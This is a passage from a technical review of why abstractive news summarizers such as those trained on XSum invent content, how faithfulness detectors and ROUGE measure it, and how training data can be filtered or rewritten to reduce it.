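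Ji and colleagues note that most researchers still treat extrinsic hallucinations with caution. In the summaries that Cao and colleagues labeled, about half of the added details were false or unverifiable.

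## Is it the new wording or the missing information that makes summaries unfaithful?

New wording and missing information both make summaries less faithful. Their effects are hard to separate because XSum's references have about twice CNN/DailyMail's share of new words and about three times its rate of unsupported content. A model trained on XSum could be unfaithful because paraphrasing is difficult, because it has learned to add details that aren't in the article, or both. When researchers adjusted the output of models trained on the two datasets to contain similar amounts of new wording, more than half of the difference in faithfulness remained.

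### How large is the difference?

Durmus and colleagues had people rate the output of several models on each dataset. They sampled 1,000 sentences per model, leaving out any that copied a whole article sentence or a continuous part of one. Five people judged whether each sentence made sense, and raters then compared 200 of the meaningful sentences with their articles. The faithfulness score is the average percentage of raters who chose "faithful".

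| | CNN/DailyMail, faithful (%) | CNN/DailyMail, novel trigrams (%) | XSum, faithful (%) | XSum, novel trigrams (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 70.05 | 13.35 | 40.33 | 97.06 |
| BertSum | 95.03 | 39.16 | 60.54 | 97.60 |
| FastRL | 68.27 | 49.74 | – | – |
| Bottom-Up | 64.17 | 42.36 | – | – |
| Convolutional network | – | – | 38.96 | 98.81 |

The pointer-generator and BertSum both score 30 to 35 points lower on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. The full difference is larger for the pointer-generator because the researchers left out copied sentences, which made up about 70% of its CNN/DailyMail sentences. If all of those were faithful, its overall faithfulness rate on CNN/DailyMail would be 91% (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70). Dreyer and colleagues, who included copied sentences, measured 92.5%. The model produced no such copies on XSum, so the full difference is about 50 points.

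Requiring sentences to make sense probably makes the XSum models look better than they are. Only 66% of judgments of the pointer-generator's XSum sentences were "meaningful", compared with 93% on CNN/DailyMail. One rejected sentence says Stoke City won "over Stoke City at Stoke".

Raters also disagreed more about XSum. On average, 95% of raters agreed with the majority about BertSum's CNN/DailyMail sentences, but only 70% did about its XSum sentences. Some of the 40 points that BertSum loses on XSum therefore come from disagreement among raters. Dreyer and colleagues combined the raters' answers into one verdict per sentence and found BertSum 90.0% faithful on CNN/DailyMail and 36.8% on XSum. The gap is large by either method, but its size depends on how researchers count the raters' answers.

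Comparing models on the same dataset shows that new wording can't be the only cause, because the model also matters. On CNN/DailyMail, BertSum and Bottom-Up have similar shares of novel trigrams, but their faithfulness scores are 31 points apart. BertSum also uses more new wording than the pointer-generator and is much more faithful, at least among the sentences that people rated.

### Do the models make the same kinds of errors?

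Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, classified the errors in 2,250 summaries. Five models wrote the 1,250 CNN/DailyMail summaries and four wrote the 1,000 XSum summaries. Three people checked each sentence, and a sentence counted as wrong if at least two found an error. At least one sentence was wrong in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. The pointer-generator model, which was used on both datasets, made errors in 26% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries and more than 96% of its XSum summaries.

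These rates understate the difference per sentence. CNN/DailyMail summaries have three sentences on average, and each can contain an error. If errors occurred independently, a rate of 43% per summary would mean about 17% of the sentences were wrong, compared with 92% on XSum.

On XSum, the most common errors were extrinsic hallucinations. The second most common were *entity errors*, in which the summary reports something from the article but attaches it to the wrong person or thing. On CNN/DailyMail, the two most common types were entity errors and *coreference errors*, such as a "they" that refers to the wrong people or to nobody. Pagnoni and colleagues looked for coreference errors between sentences, so a one-sentence XSum summary could not have any.

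Goyal and Durrett (2021) found a similar contrast in smaller samples in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. In 100 summaries from BART trained on XSum, 60% of the errors were extrinsic and 40% intrinsic. Only 14% of a set of CNN/DailyMail summaries from ten models contained errors, most of them intrinsic. These errors usually came from shortening or joining sentences. One summary described two boys from Delaware as "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in a hospital after a trip to the islands.

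Models make many extrinsic errors on XSum, as we would expect if they learned from unsupported references. But these errors don't prove that the references are the cause, because a failed paraphrase can also add something that isn't in the article. For example, a model might write that a council will "restore" a building that the council only plans to reopen.

Missing information also doesn't explain the intrinsic errors well, because the correct information was in the article and the model misused it. Goyal and Durrett think these errors come largely from the abstractive style of the references, which teaches models to combine information from distant parts of an article.

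### Changing the wording of the training summaries

A more direct test is to train the same model on summaries with different amounts of new wording. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) did this in *Faithful or Extractive?* with two other datasets. They rejected CNN/DailyMail because its references copy too much to be useful for studying rewording, and XSum because so many of its references contain hallucinations.

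One of their datasets, Gigaword, pairs the first sentence of a news article with its headline. The other, WikiHow, pairs a paragraph of instructions from the wikiHow website with a one-sentence summary. The researchers sorted each dataset's training pairs by coverage, the share of the reference summary's words that come from the article. They divided each dataset's pairs into four groups of similar size and fine-tuned a separate BART model on each group. Three people judged each model's summaries of 200 articles.

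For a paragraph about hiring outside help, the model trained on the most abstractive quarter of WikiHow wrote, "Conduct an initial search for qualified contractors and freelancers." The model trained on the most extractive quarter wrote, "Look for contractors and freelancers to bid on the work." Both summaries are faithful, but only the second consists entirely of words from the article.

On average, the models that used more new words were less faithful:

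| Training data | Gigaword, coverage (%) | Gigaword, faithful (%) | WikiHow, coverage (%) | WikiHow, faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most abstractive quarter | 50.25 | 71.83 | 67.82 | 81.34 |
| Second quarter | 60.57 | 79.50 | 76.21 | 85.34 |
| Third quarter | 73.64 | 86.67 | 80.35 | 87.59 |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.94 | 89.17 | 91.08 | 90.19 |
| All the data | 76.12 | 83.33 | 82.52 | 88.28 |

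The paper's main results probably have the coverage and faithfulness labels for WikiHow swapped, so the columns are reversed here. As printed, the main results show faithfulness rising from 67.82% to 91.08%, or about 23 points. With the labels corrected, it rises by about 9 points. The paper's next set of results gives the model trained on all the data a coverage of 82.52% and a faithfulness of 88.28%, the reverse of the main results. The paper also describes a system that selects among the summaries of the four models, and one version of it has an average coverage of 64.24%. Coverage that low would be hard to reach if even the most abstractive model averaged 81.34%.

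Ladhak and colleagues plot the four models of each dataset on a graph of faithfulness against coverage and connect the points to form a *trade-off curve*, which shows how faithful a plain model is at each level of copying. A method that improves faithfulness without simply copying more should score above the curve.

Loss truncation, one of the methods tested, ignores training examples that the model predicts very poorly. On Gigaword it raised faithfulness from 83.33% to 87.17%, but it also raised coverage to 79.55%. At that coverage, the curve shows about 88% faithfulness, so a plain model that copied as much would have been at least as faithful.

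The model trained on all of Gigaword is also about 4 points below the curve. This may be an effect of averaging rather than harm from the mixed training data. If a model copies heavily for some articles and rewords freely for others, its averages will fall near a straight line between the two ends of the curve. At 76% coverage, that line is at about 84%, close to the model's actual score.

New wording doesn't have to make a summary unfaithful. For each article, Ladhak and colleagues selected the summary with the most new wording among those that people had judged faithful. On Gigaword, the selected summaries were 98% faithful and had an average coverage of 63.55%, well below the 76.12% of the model trained on all the data. The high faithfulness is expected because the researchers used the human ratings to choose the summaries, but the low coverage means that for many articles, at least one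 of the models had produced a faithful summary with substantial rewording.

### Why the four groups don't isolate wording

Sorting references by coverage also tends to sort them by unsupported content. A name or date that isn't in the article usually adds a new word, which lowers coverage just as a paraphrase does. Gigaword headlines average about eight words, and in a headline of that length, one unsupported word lowers coverage by 12.5 percentage points. The most abstractive quarter may therefore contain both the most paraphrasing and the most unsupported details. Ladhak and colleagues did not measure unsupported content in each group, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

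This is a particular concern for Gigaword, because the model receives only the first sentence of each article, while the headline writer could use the whole story. *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (2020) describes the same problem and tries to fix it by removing training headlines that did not follow from their source text. The retrained model's headlines were much more truthful, with no clear change in ROUGE. Training on unsupported headlines can therefore make a model less faithful, although removing them may also have changed how much new wording the model used.

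The WikiHow groups also differ in length. Articles average 51 words and summaries 7.6 in the most abstractive quarter, compared with 92 and 5.5 in the most extractive quarter. Longer articles contain more words that a summary can match, which raises coverage, and shorter summaries have less room for mistakes. On Gigaword, the lengths are nearly the same in all four groups, so length can't explain its 17-point rise in faithfulness.

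Even if we attribute the whole trade-off to wording, it seems too small to explain the difference in faithfulness between CNN/DailyMail and XSum. About 5% of the words in BertSum's summaries are new on CNN/DailyMail and 29% on XSum, so its coverage is about 95% and 71%. If we extend the two curves slightly at the upper end, faithfulness differs by 5 to 8 points between these coverage values. The actual difference in the ratings by Durmus and colleagues was 34 points.

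This estimate is rough because the texts and raters were different, and because coverage ignores the length of copied passages.

### Controlling how much a trained model copies

Dreyer and colleagues measured copying with MINT, which counts both short and long copied passages. They took BART models fine-tuned on different datasets and varied the wording of the summaries by changing only the decoding step. This let them compare summaries of the same articles by the same model with different amounts of copying.

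Their method assigns a discount to every copied fragment, depending on its length |f| in words:

λₕ(|f|) = 2^(−|f|² ÷ h²)

The strength of the discount depends on h, the length of a copied fragment that halves a summary's score. If h is 4, a four-word fragment halves the score, and an eight-word fragment divides it by 16. Two separate four-word fragments divide it only by 4, although they contain the same number of copied words as the eight-word fragment. The formula squares the length because a long copied passage is easier to recognize than scattered words.

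Decoding then searches for the summary with the highest value of:

P(summary | article) × the product of λₕ(|f|) over all copied fragments

Beam search builds a summary word by word, so the method applies the discount in steps. When a word extends a fragment from l − 1 to l words, it multiplies the word's probability by λₕ(l) ÷ λₕ(l − 1), which equals 2^(−(2l − 1) ÷ h²). Each additional copied word therefore gets a larger discount than the one before.

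In the library example, suppose a model has copied "The council will" from the article and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "reopen", the article's next word, and 0.2 to "restore". Choosing "reopen" would make the copied fragment four words long. With h at 4, the multiplier is 0.74, which lowers "reopen" to 0.44, still higher than "restore". With h at 2, the multiplier is 0.30, which lowers "reopen" to 0.18, so "restore" has the higher score.

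Replacing λₕ with 1 ÷ λₕ turns the penalty into a reward and makes the model copy more. Dreyer and colleagues used both versions, with 600 test articles from each dataset:

| Decoding | CNN/DailyMail, MINT (%) | CNN/DailyMail, faithful (%) | XSum, MINT (%) | XSum, faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reward for copying (h = 1) | – | – | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| Reward for copying (h = 2) | 9.7 | 94.8 | 74.5 | 51.7 |
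| Unchanged | 17.6 | 91.2 | 80.8 | 45.3 |
| Mild penalty (h = 4) | 43.5 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 43.7 |
| Strong penalty (h = 2) | 70.8 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 40.7 |

Three raters checked one randomly chosen sentence from each summary against the nine most similar sentences in the article. When Dreyer and colleagues had one set of 600 summaries rated twice, several weeks apart, the results were 91.2% and 92.0%, so the averages seem stable.

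Both models became less faithful as they copied less. Between the most extractive and most abstractive settings, faithfulness fell by 18 points for the CNN/DailyMail model and 13 for the XSum model. This is better evidence that wording affects faithfulness than the comparison of training groups, because each model and its training data stayed the same.

Besides changing the wording, the penalty forces the model to use words to which it assigns lower probability, and this may cause some of the loss in faithfulness. The mild penalty doesn't seem to have damaged the CNN/DailyMail summaries overall. ROUGE-L rose slightly, from 41.0 to 41.5, and people more often preferred the penalized summaries for both informativeness and coherence. The researchers did not repeat this quality comparison for the strong penalty.

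### How much of the difference remains?

To compare the datasets, Dreyer and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's results and read off the faithfulness at a MINT score of 50%. It was 84.4% for the CNN/DailyMail model and 56.7% for the XSum model.

With unchanged decoding, the two models differed in faithfulness by 45.9 points. When both had a MINT score of 50%, they differed by 27.7 points, about 60% of the original difference. This suggests that wording explains only part of the difference, since the models would be equally faithful at the same MINT score if it explained all of it.

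The XSum value is an extrapolation, because even the strongest reward for copying lowered the model's MINT score only to 55.8%. We can avoid extrapolating by comparing the models at MINT scores within the range of both models' results. At 55.8%, the XSum model was 53.7% faithful, and linear interpolation between the neighboring CNN/DailyMail results gives about 82%, a difference of 29 points. At 70.8%, the CNN/DailyMail model was 76.7% faithful, and the same method gives about 52% for XSum, a difference of 25 points. So 54% to 62% of the original difference remains, depending on the MINT score at which the models are compared.

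The journalists' summaries in CNN/DailyMail have a MINT score of 59.6%. With the strongest reward, the XSum model copied slightly more than those journalists did, but nearly half of its rated sentences were unfaithful. The CNN/DailyMail model reworded more than the journalists did under the strong penalty and was still faithful about three-quarters of the time.

Rewarding the XSum model for copying can't remove everything it learned from its reference summaries. A summary can copy most of a sentence and still add a false name or date, and one added word has little effect on its MINT score.

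The XSum results would probably have been even lower if the raters had seen only the text the model was given. Dreyer and colleagues put the BBC's first sentence back into the article before showing it to the raters. If a model correctly guessed "2016" in the Goldsmith story, the raters would find the year in the restored sentence and count it as faithful. Many of the XSum model's errors must therefore be details that even the complete story doesn't support.

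### Removing information from the articles

The MINT experiment can show how much of the difference remains after controlling for wording, but not whether missing information causes what remains. Another comparison by Dreyer and colleagues comes closer to testing this because it changes how much of the article the model receives.

Two BART models were trained on Multi-News, where each reference summary covers several articles. Those articles were cut to a combined 800 words for one model and 500 for the other. Both models were trained on the same full reference summaries, so more of the summary content was unsupported in the 500-word version. The publisher and subjects were also the same.

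With unchanged decoding, the model trained on articles cut to 800 words was 73.5% faithful, and the model trained on articles cut to 500 words was 66.5% faithful. Dreyer and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, because the model learns to hallucinate when a reference summary includes facts from the part of the article they cut off.

Those figures don't hold wording constant, because the 500-word model also had a higher MINT score (45.9%, compared with 37.0% for the 800-word model). At a MINT score of 50%, the fitted values are 68.9% for the 800-word model and 64.4% for the 500-word model. The difference shrinks from 7 points to 4.5, so missing information still seems to matter when the amount of new wording is the same.

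With 600 summaries per setting, the difference between two results could easily be off by 5 points. The finding is more convincing because the 800-word model also does better at other levels of new wording. For example, at a MINT score of 56.1%, it was 68.5% faithful, while interpolating between the 500-word model's nearest results gives about 62%.

The effect is much smaller than the remaining difference between CNN/DailyMail and XSum, but the two are not directly comparable. Both Multi-News models learned from shortened articles, so the experiment measures the effect of removing 300 more words, not the effect of using complete articles. The experiment also removes the end of a set of news reports, which often repeats earlier facts, while XSum removes the sentence that introduces the main people and places.

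The experiment also combines two effects, because the 500-word model both learned from references that were less well supported and had less information when it wrote its own summaries. The training references seem to matter on their own, since BART wrote far fewer unsupported names after Nan and colleagues filtered XSum's training pairs.

Later language models allow a similar comparison without fine-tuning. McKeown (2024), in *Addressing Large Language Models that Lie*, reports that models trained to follow instructions wrote almost perfectly faithful summaries of XSum articles when they received no example summaries. With five examples in the prompt, faithfulness scores fell by 20 to 30 points. Missing information in an article therefore doesn't force a model to invent details. The examples may have led the models to invent details, but they may also have led them to use more new wording.

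### What else differs between CNN/DailyMail and XSum?

Sentence length could explain part of the remaining difference. Reference sentences typically have about 14 words in CNN/DailyMail and 23 in XSum, so an XSum sentence has more places for an error. At a MINT score of 50%, 84.4% of the CNN/DailyMail model's sentences were faithful. If every word carried the same risk, 23-word sentences would be faithful 0.844^(23 ÷ 14) of the time, or about 76%. That would account for roughly 9 of the 28 points. This is only an illustration, because it uses the lengths of reference sentences instead of generated ones, and some words are much riskier than others.

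The number of sentences in a summary also matters. A CNN/DailyMail model can write three or four highlights about different parts of a story and keep each close to one article sentence. An XSum model has to describe the story in a single sentence, which often means joining facts from several places. Joining sentences is a common source of errors even in CNN/DailyMail models. Penalizing or rewarding a model for copying doesn't change the task it learned.

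CNN, the Daily Mail and the BBC also cover different subjects, and their journalists may assume different background knowledge. None of the experiments trains a model on CNN or Daily Mail articles with their first sentences removed, which would test the effect of XSum's construction without changing the publisher.

XL-Sum could provide another test, because its summaries have nearly as much new wording as XSum's but about half the rate of unsupported information. If a model trained on its English BBC stories were much more faithful than one trained on XSum, neither the BBC's style nor the amount of new wording would be likely to explain the difference.

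## Do standard evaluation scores detect invented content?

ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, is very poor at detecting invented content. It measures overlap with the reference summary and doesn't use the article, so on XSum a model can score higher by guessing details that the journalist included but the article doesn't support. Scores that compare the summary with the article detect more invented content, but many of them also give higher scores to summaries that copy from the article.

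### How a false summary earns points

In the Goldsmith story, the pointer-generator's summary gets the candidate's first name and party wrong and says he has become mayor. Maynez and colleagues give the summary a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7, higher than the scores for two of the other four models. Eight of its words match the BBC's sentence, five exactly ("Goldsmith", "has", "been", "the" and "London") and three once their endings are removed ("mayor" and "mayoral", "Conservative" and "Conservatives", "elected" and "election"). The word "elected" therefore raises the score, even though the claim that Goldsmith was elected is false.

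A faithful paraphrase can score much lower. The article supports everything in "Mr Goldsmith won an online vote to become the Tory candidate for mayor", but this sentence shares only four words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 8/29, or 27.6%.

ROUGE also rewards guesses that are usually wrong. Suppose a summary shares m words with the reference, and the two texts have L words in total. ROUGE-1 is then 2m/L. If the model adds one guessed word that has a probability p of matching the reference, the expected score becomes:

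2(m + p) ÷ (L + 1)

This is higher than 2m/L whenever p is greater than m/L, which is half the original score. The BERT-based model averaged a ROUGE-1 of 38.4 on the 500 XSum articles that Maynez and colleagues studied. For a summary with that score, adding a guessed name or date raises the expected ROUGE-1 if the guess has more than a 19% chance of matching.

Maynez and colleagues also used Spearman's rank correlation to compare several automatic scores with their annotators' judgments. A correlation of 0 means the two rankings of the summaries are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical.

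| Score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

BERTScore compares the meanings of words in context, so it can give credit for synonyms. It still detects invented content no better than ROUGE-1, probably because it uses the same reference summaries, most of which contain unsupported content.

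Durmus and colleagues found that ROUGE correlates only weakly with faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail (0.13 to 0.15) and has no statistically significant correlation with it on XSum. In one of their examples, the reference summary describes a rescue mission that an Indian air force and Nepalese army medical team launched after an earthquake. The model wrote that the team had died in the earthquake, but its sentence still had a high ROUGE-L score.

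### Comparing the summary with the article

The entailment and question-answering scores don't need a reference summary. Researchers train an *entailment* model on pairs of texts that people have labeled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, they give the model the article as the first text and the summary as the second, and use the probability of "implies" as the score. The version that Maynez and colleagues built classified 41.8% of the BERT-based model's summaries as entailed, while the annotators found only 26.9% faithful.

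Question-answering detectors break the summary into smaller claims. The one by Durmus and colleagues, FEQA, has three steps:

1. It hides a name or noun phrase in the summary, and a language model writes a question to which the hidden phrase is the answer.
2. A second model answers the question using only the article.
3. The program measures the word overlap between this answer and the hidden phrase, and averages the results over all the questions.

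For the false library summary, "Firefighters rescued two people from floodwater in the old library", one question might be "What did firefighters rescue two people from?" The article's answer is "the roof", which doesn't match "floodwater", so the score drops. But it would drop just as much for the correct summary, because "flames" doesn't match "the roof" either.

Another question might be "Whom did firefighters rescue from floodwater?" The article's answer, "two people", matches the summary, even though the question contains the invented detail. Maynez and colleagues think this problem helps explain why their question-answering score had a correlation of only 0.044. Their system generated the question "What type of mine has collapsed?" from a garbled XSum summary about a coal mine collapsing because of the loss of a coal mine. The article gave the expected answer, "coal".

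Durmus and colleagues tested FEQA and several other scores on 748 sentences from CNN/DailyMail models and 286 from XSum models. All the scores in this table compare the sentence with the article, including ROUGE. The figures are Pearson correlations with human ratings of faithfulness:

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.120 | −0.026 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.133 | −0.058 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.126 | −0.064 |
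| BERTScore | 0.111 | 0.101 |
| Entailment | 0.028 | −0.056 |
| FEQA | 0.320 | 0.263 |

Overlap with the article correlates weakly with faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail but not significantly on XSum, where nearly every summary is heavily reworded. FEQA is the only score that correlates significantly with faithfulness on XSum.

The two studies disagree about which approach is better. Durmus and colleagues used an older entailment model, which often wrongly treated overlapping words as support. They also left out nonsensical sentences, so their question-answering system wasn't tested on summaries like the one about the coal mine. The results are therefore better evidence about particular systems than about entailment or question answering in general.

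### Do detectors mistake copying for faithfulness?

Maynez and colleagues point out that a system could get a perfect entailment score by copying each article's first sentence, because an article always entails that sentence. They therefore recommend using entailment together with a reference-based score such as ROUGE.

The high score is correct, since a copied sentence is normally faithful. But a model's score can improve because it has become better at rewording or just because it copies more. Ladhak and colleagues found that three detectors gave higher scores to Gigaword models with higher coverage. The detectors were an entailment model; FactCC, a classifier trained on article sentences that a program has altered to create errors; and DAE, which checks whether the article supports each grammatical link between words in the summary. These results don't prove that the detectors were biased,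 because people also rated the models that copied more as more faithful.

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, provide stronger evidence. Using human ratings of 16 summarization systems on CNN/DailyMail, they found that FactCC's scores correlated more strongly with density, the measure of copied passage length (0.59), than with the human ratings (0.36). For DAE, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.38. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did.

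They also tested how often each score picked the more faithful of two systems:

| Score | All pairs of systems (%) | Pairs of faithful, more abstractive systems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |
| Detector trained to ignore density | 85.3 | 59.2 |

The second column covers systems that people rated above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness and whose density was below 30. That limit is generous, since the reference summaries have a density of about 3.5. Even so, the first three scores did worse than chance in this group.

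For the last row, the researchers trained a detector to judge faithfulness while penalizing it for encoding information about density. This detector did better in both columns, so the bias towards copying is avoidable.

### Newer summarizers are harder to check

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine sets of human judgments of CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact. The benchmark separates older models, such as the pointer-generator, from early Transformers and from the newest fine-tuned models of the time (BART, Pegasus and T5).

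Its measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of two rates: the share of faithful summaries that a detector accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. A detector that accepts everything scores 50%, however rare errors are. The table gives the results for the oldest and newest groups:

| Detector | CNN/DailyMail, older models | CNN/DailyMail, newest models | XSum, older models | XSum, newest models |
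|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 69.7 | 59.4 | – | 73.1 |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 65.2 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 80.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv (entailment) | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| ChatGPT, asked directly | 74.3 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 62.6 |

On CNN/DailyMail, every detector did worse on summaries from the newest models, by about 10 points on average. The older models made obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves. Scores didn't drop this way on XSum, but most were low to begin with. DAE was the best detector for the newest XSum models but one of the worst for the newest CNN/DailyMail models. It had an advantage on XSum because its training data included human judgments of XSum summaries.

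Most detectors produce a number, so using them to label summaries "faithful" or "unfaithful" requires a cutoff. Tang and colleagues found that the best cutoff for each of these detectors was lower on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. Heavily reworded summaries get lower scores even when they are faithful, so a cutoff that suits CNN/DailyMail would reject many faithful XSum summaries.

Some detectors also missed a larger share of invented content on XSum. Among summaries whose only errors were invented names or other noun phrases, QAFactEval caught 79.1% on CNN/DailyMail and 55.1% on XSum, while QuestEval caught 72.3% and 40.6%, respectively. ChatGPT did better on XSum, catching 74.2% compared with 63.2% on CNN/DailyMail.

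### Detectors based on large language models

Most of today's leading detectors are also more accurate on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list balanced accuracies from a public leaderboard as of November 2026. Its AggreFact portions appear to contain the same summaries by BART, Pegasus and T5 that Tang and colleagues used. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) gives figures for MiniCheck, an earlier and much smaller detector:

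| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 69.9 | 74.3 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 67.2 | 75.5 |
| Clef | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| Decider v1.2 | 65.5 | 77.9 |
| nimble-v4-max | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| GauntletScore | 76.45 | 74.95 |

The four detectors in the middle are "decision models", which answer closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. GauntletScore combines the answers of three models and counts evidence against a claim only if two of them agree. Progress has been modest since 2022, when the best results for these groups of summaries were 70.3% on CNN/DailyMail and 73.1% on XSum.

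The CNN/DailyMail figures are less certain than they look because only about 57 of the 558 test summaries are unfaithful. Accuracy on these summaries makes up half of the balanced accuracy, so classifying one of them differently changes the result by almost 0.9 percentage points.

Some of the human labels may also be wrong. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people often accept a summary of several sentences when most of it is right. They used five language models to check each sentence separately. In 2% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries that people had labeled faithful, all five models found a fault in at least one sentence. A manual review confirmed 10 of 13 such sentences as unfaithful. The share is small, but it matters because only a tenth of the summaries are labeled unfaithful. This bias can't affect XSum labels, because each XSum summary is a single sentence.

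A detector that is biased against new wording can still do well on XSum, because new words in XSum summaries are often unsupported. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five modern detectors on 11 datasets and found that they were biased against highly paraphrased text. The detectors were also biased against text that drew on distant parts of the source, which a one-sentence summary of a whole article often has to do.

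Detectors can respond to other superficial features. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added empty phrases to summaries. In one case, appending "The document discusses" raised MiniCheck's score from 0.005 to 0.49. When they asked GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, to rate the summaries, its scores were much harder to inflate this way.

However, GPT-4o-mini sometimes relied on its training instead of the source. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it articles altered to contradict well-known facts, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases. With ordinary articles, it made comparable mistakes in 0.2% of cases. The same tendency could lead a language model to accept "2016" in the Goldsmith summary because it learned the election date in training.

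*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) concludes that language models usually agree with human judgments better than other automatic scores do. But the results depend heavily on which model is used. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports that when two models checked the same 1,000 Bangla summaries, GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5%. A human check of 200 summaries suggested that GPT-5.2 was too lenient.

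In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a language model detected invented content better than existing detectors when its prompt included other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors. This method needs people to annotate summaries of every article, so it is more useful for comparing summarizers on a fixed test set than for checking summaries of new articles.

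### Adjusting the score for copying

Even a perfect detector would give its highest score to a system that only copied. Dreyer and colleagues therefore combine faithfulness with MINT, their measure of abstractiveness:

adjusted score = (2 × faithfulness + MINT) ÷ 3

With unchanged decoding, BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries were 91.2% faithful and had a MINT score of 17.6%, so their adjusted score is (2 × 91.2 + 17.6) ÷ 3, or 66.7. The XSum model's summaries were 45.3% faithful and had a MINT score of 80.8%, for an adjusted score of about 57. The adjustment reduces the difference between the models from 46 points to fewer than 10, although the XSum summaries are no more reliable.

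The weights are hard to justify. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that no weighting is correct in advance, and say they follow the common practice of counting the more important measure twice. With these weights, a system that copied everything perfectly would score 66.7, the same as BART with unchanged decoding. Under the strong penalty for copying, BART's faithfulness falls to 76.7%, but its MINT score rises to 70.8% and its adjusted score to 74.7. If faithfulness counted four times as much as MINT, the ranking would reverse, and BART would score 76.5 with unchanged decoding and 75.5 with the strong penalty. Comparing a system with the trade-off curve avoids choosing a weight, but requires results at several levels of copying.

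Adjusting for copying also can't correct a detector's mistakes. On CNN/DailyMail, people judged 91.2% of BART's summaries faithful and 81.5% of FastRL's, but BART's FactCC score was 75.9% and FastRL's was 86.8%. FastRL's MINT score is also slightly higher, so no weighting of FactCC and MINT would rank BART first.

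## Can a model be trained to reword without inventing?

Models can be trained to reword without inventing, but so far only to a limited extent. Several methods make summaries more faithful, but some of them also make the model copy more. A useful method has to produce more faithful summaries than a plain model that copies just as much. The trade-off curve from Ladhak and colleagues allows this comparison, though few studies of these methods make it.

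### Removing references with unsupported names

The simplest remedy is to leave faulty references out of the training data, as Nan and colleagues did with XSum pairs that contain unsupported names. After this filtering, BART wrote far fewer unsupported names. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams et al., 2022) reports that the filter kept 99% of the CNN/DailyMail pairs but only 66% of the XSum pairs, or about 135,000.

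Filtering out whole pairs discards good training material, because a single word such as "UK" can disqualify a reference that otherwise paraphrases its article well. The filter also misses most unsupported content, because it checks only names. If 77% of XSum's training references contain unsupported content, as its test references do, about 65% of those left after filtering would still contain some, even if the filter removed only faulty references.

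The references that pass the filter probably also copy a little more on average, since they contain fewer new names. Some of BART's improvement may therefore come from more copying, and the rate of unsupported names doesn't measure how much.

Another option is to copy names deliberately. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* adds a mechanism for this to the model. It reports more accurate names on four datasets, with almost no change in how well the summaries covered the important content. Copying names limits rewording only slightly, since writers have the least reason to reword them.

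### Rewriting the references

Filtering is impractical when most references are faulty. Adams and colleagues worked with hospital records, using the doctor's account of a patient's stay as the reference and the earlier notes as the source. Only 60% of the medical terms in the references appeared in the notes, and 59% of the reference sentences counted as unsupported. The researchers rewrote these sentences instead of deleting them:

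1. They matched each reference sentence with up to five sentences from the notes.
2. They took the supported sentences and had a BART model damage them by replacing phrases and medical terms.
3. They trained another BART model to restore the original sentence from the damaged one and the matching notes.
4. They applied this second model to the roughly 595,000 unsupported sentences. It wrote ten versions of each, with different amounts of copying, and a program kept the version with the best score.

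In one reference sentence, a patient received two cough medicines, neither of which appears in the matching notes. The rewritten sentence keeps the cough, drops the medicines and adds a breathing machine, which is in the notes.

The researchers then trained summarizers on different versions of the references. "Copied" in this table means that they replaced each unsupported sentence with the most similar sentence from the notes:

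| Training references | Medical terms not in the notes (%) | Sentences that the notes entail (%) | Supported reference terms included (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| Filtered | 18.4 | 61.6 | 46.9 |
| Copied | 5.4 | 78.6 | 52.4 |
| Rewritten, less abstractive | 3.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Rewritten, more abstractive | 5.6 | 76.3 | 57.1 |

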